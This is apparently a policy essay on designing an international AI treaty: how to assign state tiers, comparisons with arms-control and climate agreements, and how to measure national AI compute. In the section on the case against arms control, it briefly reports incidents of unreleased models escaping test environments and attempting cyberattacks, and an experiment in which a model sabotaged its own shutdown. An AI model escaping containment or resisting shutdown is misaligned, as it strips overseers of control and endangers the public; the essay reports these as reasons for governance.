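The draft is much vaguer about what the leading states owe the others. Its parties undertake to collaborate in good faith on spreading the benefits of safe AI, and to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race. The commitment to negotiate follows Article VI of the NPT almost word for word and would be just as hard to enforce.

Scholefield and colleagues attach duties to development above the threshold, wherever it happens and whether it is private, public, civilian or military, so that the treaty need not rank states. Developers would submit to model tests and to audits of their security and management. If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would be effective only with both the United States and China, but it would give neither special legal status.

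States would still fall into tiers, because only some have an AI safety institute. The paper lists institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and finds that China had no official one, though five Chinese bodies did similar work. Those institutes would set the threshold and judge the models, while states without one would have to accept their findings or rely on a regional body. A division based on expertise is easier to defend than one based on power, but it still leaves most governments without a vote on where the threshold is set or how models are judged.

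Some of the proposals the paper reviews handle exceptions differently from the NPT. They would prohibit national training above a threshold but let a joint international laboratory exceed it, so all the parties would share the exception. Scholefield and colleagues reject even this exception and would apply the same oversight to an international institute as to anyone else.

MIRI's draft has the most uniform prohibition but distributes power the most unequally. Every party, including the United States and China, accepts the same ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and must place any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's governing body, the Executive Council. MIRI describes their membership as "perhaps ultimately" permanent, although the draft allows for more members.

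The Council would adopt the budget, appoint the head of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day and approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. A developer in Brazil or France that wanted to train a model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector present at the data centre. Training in the United States would also need a Chinese inspector's approval, so the two leading powers would check each other, but no other party would have a comparable check on them.

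Two less obvious provisions widen this gap. Every Council member must agree to an inspection of a suspicious site, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, and the suspected state has no vote. Amendments to MIRI's draft also take effect once the Council agrees on them. Other parties may recommend amendments but cannot block them. A government that disliked an amendment could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable.

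Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on practical grounds. They argue that no agreement can work without the two leading AI states, and that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They also put one heavier duty on the upper tier, since only Council members pay for the regular budget. These are good reasons for giving the two states a large role, but weaker reasons for letting each of them block inspections of itself, and weaker still for letting them rewrite the obligations of everyone else. Drafters could remove both of those powers without changing the common ban.

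### Equal ceilings or a ratio

Within the upper tier, the United States and China could have the same limits or limits in proportion to what they already have. The choice depends on what the treaty limits. Suppose state A has 1 million H100-equivalents and state B has 100,000. If neither may have more than 100,000, A gives up nine-tenths of its chips and B gives up none. If both must halve their stock, A keeps its tenfold advantage. If the treaty limits only the size of a single training run, both keep all their chips and follow the same rule.

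Under that last option, which looks equal, A could still break out of the treaty faster than B. At 40 per cent of peak speed, A could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 29 days, while B would need about 290. B would probably ask for some limit on A's hardware or for very early warning of a breach. To address this danger, Scher and colleagues let the Council cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, but they do not set national shares.

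The best-known attempt to set national shares is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the first three. The parties had to scrap dozens of ships, and Britain, long the leading naval power, accepted equality with the United States.

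Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American figure and settled for 60. In exchange, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which gave the smaller Japanese fleet an advantage close to home. The bargain stopped an expensive battleship race for more than a decade. But the treaty set no total for cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead. Many Japanese officers also resented the lower number as a mark of inferior rank. Japan demanded equality, gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and was free of the limits by the end of 1936.

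A ratio would be harder to agree on for AI. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, expected China to produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) puts the figure at around 4 per cent. A ratio based on current output would therefore be between 25:1 and 50:1. It is hard to imagine Beijing signing that, or Washington accepting 5:3. Warships also took years to build, whereas the number of AI chips grows so quickly that any agreed shares could soon be out of date.

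The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly used equal ceilings. Mahmood, a columnist for Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, cites SALT II, START and New START and argues that such treaties worked because they regulated equals, or because one side had concluded that it could not win. He also claims that no two unequal states have ever agreed to limit a strategically critical technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or held back the other's development. The Washington Naval Treaty is at least a partial counterexample, since it held Japan to three-fifths of the American total. But Japan later left the treaty, which supports his broader point that unequal limits are fragile.

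Mahmood also reports that US policymakers want to extend the American lead to as much as two years before they negotiate an AI agreement with China, but he names no official or document. The closest published argument is McGuire's, which he made on his own behalf shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He put the American lead at eight months and thought tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. He argued that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would be more likely to comply because it would expect to be caught cheating. While the gap looks small, he argued, China has every reason to use talks on AI safety to catch up. At the only official dialogue on the subject under Biden, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

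The obvious difficulty with the plan is that China may not accept it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) agree that Washington needs leverage, and propose a threat to throttle trade, but they argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Chinese suspicion is already strong. In September 2026, China's *Global Times* quoted experts who saw both sides of the American debate over slowing AI as ways to contain China, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Both outlets are state-controlled, so the article is better evidence of an official line than of American motives, but Chinese negotiators would be held to that line.

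The plan also works only if Beijing loses hope of catching up, and McGuire himself writes that China believes it can overcome the eight-month gap. In any case, the two governments did not wait for a two-year gap before raising the subject. AI was among the planned topics of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

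An identical ceiling on dangerous training seems the most workable choice. It meets the test for a common duty, and neither government has to accept a lower limit than the other. The disadvantage for the United States is that if the ceiling is below what American companies can already do, they lose the benefit of being ahead in training, though they keep more chips for running the models the treaty allows. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

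### The case against any AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any agreement. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and would benefit most if everyone else slowed down while it secretly sped up. They expect that American courts and agencies would enforce the treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese developers ignored the rules. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

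Dodge and Hochberg also think that inspectors could not verify compliance. A missile has one purpose, but in their example a single AI model can do legal work, email fraud and protein design on the same day without any change that an inspector could count. They therefore argue that the United States should drop the idea of a treaty, build AI as quickly as possible, and deny China and its allies access to advanced chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and expertise.

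Dodge and Hochberg's point about relative gains is correct for many possible limits. For example, a ceiling above China's current level but below America's would at first restrain only the United States. The point is weaker if the danger comes from the technology itself as well as from the rival who owns it. Goldstein and Salib refer to several incidents in 2026 in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments inside American companies, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Keeping chips from China would not have prevented any of them. Dodge and Hochberg also describe a 2025 experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it was not explicitly told to allow shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is very important, but their remedy leaves in place the pressure to develop the most advanced ones faster.

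Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification conflicts with their own proposal to deny China chips. To do that, the United States has to know where the chips are and who uses them, which is also most of what it would need to know to verify a limit on large training runs. Their article gives examples of how hard this is, including a suspected scheme to divert restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. If this kind of evasion makes a treaty unworkable, it also weakens unilateral denial, which has no inspectors in China. Dodge and Hochberg are more convincing about how people use finished models. Scher and colleagues agree that it is much easier to verify whether someone is training a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. This is a reason to limit training and to expect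 less of a treaty once a model has been trained.

Cheating is the objection the drafts answer least well. McGuire, who has also worked on arms control with Russia, thinks China has a poor record of keeping such commitments and that an agreement made under present conditions would be impossible to verify. MIRI's draft proposes permanent on-site monitoring and separate American and Chinese verification programmes, so that neither side has to trust the other. No government has tried such monitoring on AI data centres at full scale. But denial is not a lasting alternative. Dodge and Hochberg expect the West's control over key technologies to last only five to ten years, even with good policy. After that, the United States could face a rival that has its own supply of chips and is bound by no agreement.

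Several people who want the United States to stay ahead have therefore argued for a narrow agreement. McGuire sees a shared interest in keeping terrorists from getting models that could help them make biological weapons, and he accepts that this will require cooperation in the long run. Jake Sullivan, who worked to preserve the American lead as Biden's national security adviser, calls for direct engagement on the dangers of AI in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. The 2024 understanding that humans, and never an AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons is a small precedent. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests extending the same principle to AI-accelerated biological threats before the conditions for a comprehensive deal exist. McGuire doubts that the precedent can be extended far, because he can think of no other military use of AI that both governments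 would willingly give up.

Beall (2026), formerly the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, describes the most useful version for a drafter. He would have the United States and China coordinate on a narrow floor covering the weaponisation of AI and runaway systems, and "compete without restraint above the floor". The duties on that floor are largely those where a single breach could harm everyone. Such a treaty would not need to set a ratio between the two countries, because both would accept the same prohibitions and whichever had more chips would keep them.

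## Naming states in a list or writing a test

A minimum set of prohibitions for all states needs no tiers. But if drafters also want some states to pay more, run more tests or admit more inspectors, they have to specify which ones. Existing agreements do this in five ways. Some name the states in a list or select them by what they had done before a fixed date. Others set a numerical criterion or rank states by their share of a world total, and the World Trade Organization lets its members declare their own status.

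None of the five methods meets all four criteria for a good one. A government should be able to tell in advance which tier it will be in, negotiators should be able to agree on the method, a state should not be able to escape its tier by rearranging its figures, and the result should still make sense ten years later.

### Lists of names

The UN climate convention assigns duties to developed countries by listing them in two annexes, and does not define the term. Article 4 requires the "developed country Parties and other Parties included in Annex I" to limit emissions, and those in Annex II to help pay developing countries' costs. According to Vanuatu's National Advisory Board, a government climate body, Annex I originally consisted of the 1992 members of the OECD (a club of mostly rich market economies), the European Economic Community and 11 countries then moving to a market economy. Annex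 II left out those 11 countries. By using the OECD's existing membership, negotiators avoided an argument about how to measure responsibility or wealth.

The Kyoto Protocol added its own list, Annex B, which gave each party an emissions limit for 2008 to 2012 as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The limit was 92 percent for the European Community, 93 for the United States, 94 for Japan and 100 for Russia, while Australia could rise to 108 and Iceland to 110. Governments negotiated these limits one by one instead of using a formula, and the list could record a different limit for each party.

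With a named list, governments know exactly which states are covered, and no state can get off the list by adjusting its statistics, but the list goes out of date. The original Annex I, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, includes Czechoslovakia, which split in two at the end of 1992, more than a year before the convention entered into force. The Czech Republic and Slovakia replaced it only in August 1998, according to the amendment notes in the annexes (United Nations, 1992). The list has since grown to 42 states and the European Economic Community, but the other states added were Croatia, Cyprus, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco and Slovenia. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar have never been on it, although all three are now rich. Badanova calls the amendment process "highly political".

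### A date in the past

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state is written as a test but works as a list of the five nuclear powers. Article IX(3) defines such a state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no further state could ever qualify.

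The wording has two advantages. An explosion is hard to hide, so the parties never had to argue about who secretly owned a bomb. And because the cutoff date had already passed, no government could rush to test a weapon to join the privileged group.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date excludes later nuclear powers such as India and Pakistan from the category of nuclear-weapon states. Changing the date would take an amendment, which Article VIII allows only with the approval of a majority of parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

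An AI treaty could define its upper tier as the states where a developer had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP before 1 January 2026. Membership would be certain wherever good records exist, although seismographs cannot detect a training run as they can a nuclear test. But the upper tier would mostly carry burdens, and a state whose developers reached the frontier in 2028 would keep the lighter duties permanently. Moving the date into the future would not help much, because a state could avoid the burdens by delaying or concealing a large run until the date had passed.

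### A number to pass or fail

The Montreal Protocol's *Article 5*, in the amended text published by the UN Environment Programme, sets later deadlines for parties that are developing countries and consume less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the chemicals in Annex A, which are chlorofluorocarbons and halons. The protocol weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a kilogram of halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, counts as ten. A party that met the test when it joined, or at any time until 1 January 1999, could delay the main controls by ten years.

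Only half of this test is numerical. The other half, whether a state is a developing country, depends on a list that the parties adopted at their first meeting in 1989, because the protocol does not define the term.

The drafters tried to prevent gaming. Without a further rule, a country could have qualified with low consumption and then increased it freely for a decade. The original 1987 version, also published by UNEP, already barred a party that used the delay from exceeding 0.3 kilograms per person. Each country's later cuts would start from a baseline, which was its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A government could gain by letting consumption rise in those years, but only up to that limit.

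A per-person test favours populous countries. A country with a billion people could consume 300,000 tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of world consumption in 1986, and still qualify. That was defensible for refrigerators, which a growing population needs, but it would be a poor way to identify the states that could train a dangerous model.

The classification has also outlasted its original purpose. When the parties later agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a different family of chemicals, they gave the Article 5 group a slower timetable, with final steps in 2045 or 2047. So a country's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons and halons in the 1990s can still affect its obligations half a century later. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this by setting a separate criterion for each new duty, or by making the lighter status expire.

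### A share of the world total

CORSIA, the carbon offset scheme for international aviation, makes airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere when the sector's emissions rise above a baseline. The member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) created it in 2016 by an Assembly resolution. Participation is voluntary for states until the end of 2026, and the number taking part rose from 88 in 2021 to 130 in 2026.

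From 2027 to 2035 the scheme applies to states that meet either of two tests, which ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 17* (2025) restates. A state meets the first if it had more than 0.5 per cent of the world's international air traffic in 2018. The second ranks states from most traffic to least and includes them in that order until their combined share reaches 90 per cent. ICAO measures traffic in revenue tonne-kilometres, where one unit is a tonne of paying load carried one kilometre. The least developed countries, small island developing states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer.

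A share test ranks states by their share of the activity, regardless of income. It covers China and India, which had no emissions limits under Kyoto. A threshold of half a per cent also rises as the total grows. ICAO gave up most of that advantage by using only 2018 shares. A country that builds a major airline hub after 2018 stays outside the mandatory scheme until 2035, unless the Assembly changes the rule.

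The scheme also limits what airlines can gain from their state's exemption. Offsetting applies only to flights between two participating states, but it applies to every airline on those routes, including airlines based in exempt states.

### A state's own word

The World Trade Organization has no definition of a developing country. According to the WTO, members "announce for themselves" whether they are developed or developing, although others can challenge a member's use of provisions meant for developing countries. Developing status brings benefits such as higher subsidy limits. According to The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics*, developed members must keep subsidies to 5 per cent of the value of production and developing members to 10 per cent.

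Rich countries have used the option. In an older count by The Financial Express, a Bangladeshi newspaper, 89 of the 164 members called themselves developing. They included Qatar, with an income per person of $75,660, and Singapore, with $51,880.

IELP Blog's *Could WTO Members Challenge In the Dispute Settlement Process the Self-Election Status* (2017) traces self-declaration to sovereignty, under which a state may proclaim itself a developing country and others have to respect this. On that view, other members' right to challenge the status is surprising, and its legal basis is unclear. A paper carried by Third World Network, a development advocacy group, defends self-declaration. It argues that countries classify themselves by structural differences in their development, which are real whatever index one uses to draw the line.

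Self-declaration is the easiest method to agree on because states don't have to settle who belongs in which category. It would fail for the upper tier of an AI treaty, where a state would have to volunteer for heavier duties than its rivals. Badanova reports that South Africa proposed a similar rule for climate finance, telling the International Court of Justice that the duty to pay would extend to new countries "if and when they identify" as developed. Under that rule, existing donors could wait a long time for other countries to join them.

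Letting states choose their own tier works better for moving up than for moving down. CORSIA's growth before 2027 came entirely from volunteers, and the climate convention lets a state outside Annex I accept some of the duties of Annex I states. A few WTO members have also given up benefits they could have claimed. An AI treaty could let any party opt into the upper tier, perhaps in return for a seat on the treaty's council, but it should not let a party opt out of that tier.

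The table compares the five methods as they would work for an upper tier with heavier duties.

| Method | Can a government foresee its tier? | Can negotiators agree? | Can a state manipulate its place? | How does it age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Yes | Often, because they can trade over names | Only during the negotiations | Badly, unless parties can amend it easily |
| Date in the past | Yes, given good records | Only if others accept a closed group | Hardly, except by hiding the past | Very badly, since no newcomer can enter |
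| Numerical criterion | Yes, unless it is near the line | With difficulty, since they need a number and a way to measure | Yes, by moving or hiding activity | A fixed number goes out of date as technology grows |
| Share of world activity | Only roughly, since it depends on other states | With difficulty, for the same reasons | Yes, in the same ways | Well, if someone recalculates it regularly |
| Self-declaration | Yes for itself, no for others | Easily | Completely | Only as well as states choose |

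### Seven states and four tests

Much depends on the number. Suppose seven states, A to G, hold 96 per cent of the world's AI computing power and no other state has more than 0.4 per cent.

| State | Share of world AI compute (%) | Running total (%) | At least 10% | At least 5% | Cumulative 90% | At least 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 55 | Upper | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| B | 18 | 73 | Upper | Upper | Upper | Upper |
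| C | 8 | 81 | – | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| D | 6 | 87 | – | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| E | 5 | 92 | – | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| F | 3 | 95 | – | – | – | Upper |
| G | 1 | 96 | – | – | – | Upper |
| All others | 4 | 100 | – | – | – | – |

A 10 per cent test creates a group of two states, much like the council in MIRI's draft treaty, and covers 73 per cent of the world's computing power. The 5 per cent and cumulative tests happen to select the same five states, which hold 92 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 per cent adds two more states but only four percentage points.

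State E has exactly 5 per cent, so it is in the upper tier if the treaty covers shares of "at least" 5 per cent and out if it covers shares "above" 5 per cent. The wording of the cumulative test also matters for E, because adding E raises the running total from 87 to 92 per cent. ICAO's text covers states "whose cumulative share" in the ranking "reaches 90 per cent". Read literally, that describes E better than A, whose running total is only 55 per cent. A clearer clause would define the upper tier as the smallest group of states, counted from the largest down, whose combined share is at least 90 per cent.

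Because shares are relative, a state can also change tier even if its own computing power stays the same. If A doubles its computing power and nobody else adds any, the world total rises from 100 to 155 units. D's share falls to 3.9 per cent and E's to 3.2, so both drop out under the 5 per cent test, although their data centres are as dangerous as before. Under the cumulative test, only E drops out.

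A per-person test, like the Montreal Protocol's, would give stranger results. If B has 1.4 billion people and G has 6 million, G has about 13 times as much computing power per person as B. Almost any threshold that covered B would also cover G, and many would cover G but not B.

The treaty has to specify whether a union of states counts as one party or each member counts separately. If C, E and F belonged to a union that joined as one party, their combined 16 per cent would pass even the 10 per cent test, though none of them would pass alone. The climate convention listed the European Economic Community alongside its member states.

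Exemptions need more care in an AI treaty than in aviation. CORSIA, the aviation carbon-offsetting scheme, exempts landlocked developing countries. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would release such a country from the upper tier even if it hosted a foreign company's dangerous data centre.

Even the widest of these tests would miss states that matter. If the world total were 30 million H100-equivalents, a state with 0.4 per cent would have 120,000. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 24 days and pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft in less than six hours. A share test therefore suits only the duties that can safely vary between states.

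### Why negotiators often choose names

Criteria look fairer than lists because they treat similar states alike and give governments a reason they can repeat to their voters. Yet negotiators rarely discuss a threshold in the abstract. Each delegation works out which states would fall on either side, and the threshold is kept only if the powerful states accept the result. Once all the negotiators are choosing a threshold for the states it would select, it is simpler to name those states in the treaty.

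A list also makes ratification easier, because a parliament can see exactly what it is accepting. A test commits future governments to duties that may not apply until the country's AI capabilities have grown.

A test also needs figures that the parties trust and someone to settle disputes about them, whereas a list needs no figures when the treaty is signed. Airlines routinely report their traffic, but companies and armies have reasons to keep their stocks of AI chips secret.

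These are good reasons to start with names, but weaker reasons to rely on names alone in a field that changes this fast. Drafters can combine the two approaches by applying a published criterion once and listing the states that meet it, much as the nuclear test ban treaty names 44 states that the International Atomic Energy Agency had recorded as having reactors. Governments then know whether they are on the list when they sign, and the parties can use the same criterion later to decide which states to add.

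### The American attempt to sort the world

The closest real case in AI is an export rule that the United States wrote alone. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of some closed models. One aim, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was for the world's AI to run on "American rails".

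Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes how the rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen named allies, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could import chips with few limits. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get almost none. All other countries, such as India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, fell into the middle group by default.

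For 2025 to 2027, each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip speed. That is about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the cap, vetted companies could exceed it, and a government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could double it.

The bureau chose the 18 by judgement. It considered, among other things, whether a government had measures to stop chips from being diverted to rivals of the United States. But it set no score that a country in the middle group could reach to move up. It also had to decide which companies belonged to which country. As Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* explains, the main exemption for allies required the buyer, its headquarters and its ultimate parent company all to be in listed countries.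 A Chinese firm's data centre in Tokyo would therefore not have qualified.

Industry and American partners and allies protested against the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule's successor by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Nvidia condemned the rule before it was published. The European Commission objected because only 10 of the EU's 27 members were among the 18, which split the single market in two, and Poland's government complained about its own place. In May 2025, days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The bureau told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

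The episode is limited evidence about treaties because the most capable state was restricting others and accepted no duties itself. The countries in the middle group also had not negotiated their place and got little in return. Still, the protests suggest how governments react when a list ranks them below their neighbours without giving a reason they can check.

Formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The new rule drops the three groups and returns to older lists of countries, including China, that need a licence for advanced chips. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there carry a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in those five countries if the exporter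 meets reporting requirements.

The rule also sets a numerical threshold for data centres in any country. Chips need a licence if they are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, with linked data centres counted together. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Because this part of the rule depends on who uses the chips, chips going to a data centre in France can need a licence even though France is on no list.

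The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. A government can run its list this way because it controls its own exports. In a treaty, a state would have to agree beforehand to a procedure that could add its name without its further consent.

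## Measuring how much AI capacity a state has

Six measures could supply the figures for a test that sorts states by AI capacity. The table shows where each figure comes from and whether outsiders could check it without the state's cooperation.

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Installed AI chips | Chip makers' sales, company accounts, owners' declarations | Partly, because few companies make the chips |
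| Data centre power | Company statements, grid connections, satellite images | Yes for large sites, poorly for small ones |
| Chip imports | Customs records on both sides of a border | Yes, except for smuggled chips |
| Models above a threshold | Developers' publications, estimates of training compute | Only for models that developers disclose |
| Private investment | Company filings, investment databases | Fairly well, but state money is harder to trace |
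| Skilled staff | Publications, patents, career records | Only roughly |

Installed chips, counted in H100-equivalents, come closest to showing how much AI training a state could do. A plain count of chips would miss differences in their speed. *AI chips*, a data page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

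H100-equivalents are a weaker guide to how many trained models a state can run, because that also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. This difference matters little for a treaty that limits training, but one that limited the use of agents would need another unit.

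States also have to count their chips on the same date. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a state that counted in January would look much weaker than an equally capable state that counted in December. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that installation can take extra time, so the treaty should also specify whether a chip counts on delivery or only once it is running.

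Power is easier to observe, because a large site needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, but it is difficult to convert into computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's power capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, while its computing power grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. That is roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the start and 900,000 at the end. Applying the 2023 ratio to the 2025 power figure would miss more than two-fifths of the computing power.

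Manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. Analysts can therefore use import records and other customs statistics to follow the chips from there, but smuggling leaves gaps. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

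Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey, puts the world's stock at 17.1 million. The smuggled chips would therefore be between 1.7 and 9.4 per cent of the world total, and an error of that size could put a state on the wrong side of a 5 or 10 per cent threshold.

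Scher and colleagues would look for undeclared chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work and whistleblowers, then confirm the results with inspections. Regulators could also use technical methods to locate chips. American policymakers increasingly see these methods as a way to detect smuggling, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). But even a perfect location check would not reveal who is renting the chip.

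### How AI capacity is distributed

The United States is far ahead on computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share reportedly reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker.

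On other measures the distance between the two countries can be much smaller or larger.

| Measure | United States (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72 | About 10 |
| Performance of known AI clusters by location, May 2025 | About 75 | 15 |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 53 | 32 |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | 83 | 4 |

Under a 10 per cent test, China would clearly be in the upper tier if the treaty counted models and clearly outside it if the treaty counted private investment. If the treaty counted computing power added since 2022, China would be right at the threshold.

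The cluster figures come from Epoch AI, which found that Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares. In a note using the same data, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because so little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

Of the 95 models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, 50 are American and 30 are Chinese. South Korea had five, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as a technical advance, historical importance or frequent citation. That is reasonable for research, but a government placed in a higher tier because of such a choice would contest it. The list also tends to miss models that developers don't release, and several leading companies no longer disclose the figures outsiders would need to work out training compute.

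Private investment is the worst of the six measures for this purpose. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) cites the 2025 figures from Stanford's index: $285.9 billion for the United States, $12.4 billion for China and $344.7 billion for the world. Quartz points out that the Chinese figure greatly understates the country's spending because it leaves out government guidance funds. A treaty that used private investment as its measure would give lighter duties to any state that funded its AI industry with public money.

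The number of skilled staff in a state is a better guide to whether it can govern AI than to whether it can build dangerous models, so it is a suitable basis for assigning duties such as testing. The United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers, although the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. Switzerland and Singapore have the most relative to population.

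### Why counts of data centres mislead

Data centre counts are popular because they are easy to find. The United States has 5,427 data centres, 45 per cent of the world's total, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, but its share of computing power is far higher. Cai and Guan use two sources, and cite more than 5,400 American data centres in one chapter and 4,438 in another. The second source lists about 500 each for Germany and Britain and 369 for China, so a treaty that used these counts would rank China below Germany.

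A count of data centres gives a room of web servers the same weight as a campus full of AI chips. Even among large AI sites, capacity varies widely. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Counting state-backed AI supercomputers is not enough to measure a state's AI capacity, because private companies own most of the large-scale capacity. According to Stanford HAI, Europe and Central Asia had 44 state-backed AI supercomputers by 2025, and North America had 41.

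Adding up computing power from a public database can also give a wrong total. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data centre company TRG Datacenters, credits the United States alone with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Stanford's figure for the whole world. The company probably included clusters that were only planned.

### Location, ownership or use

The treaty also needs a rule for deciding whose chips they are. A chip may be located in one state, owned by a company from a second and used by a developer from a third. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone had about a quarter. Other companies use many of these chips.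 OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent their hardware from cloud providers and own very little of it.

Suppose, in the earlier example of seven states, a campus with 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in state D. A company from state A owns it, and a developer from state E rents all of it. Every other chip is in the same state as its owner and user.

| State | Share by location (%) | Share by ownership (%) | Share by use (%) |
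|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 57 | 55 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 7 |

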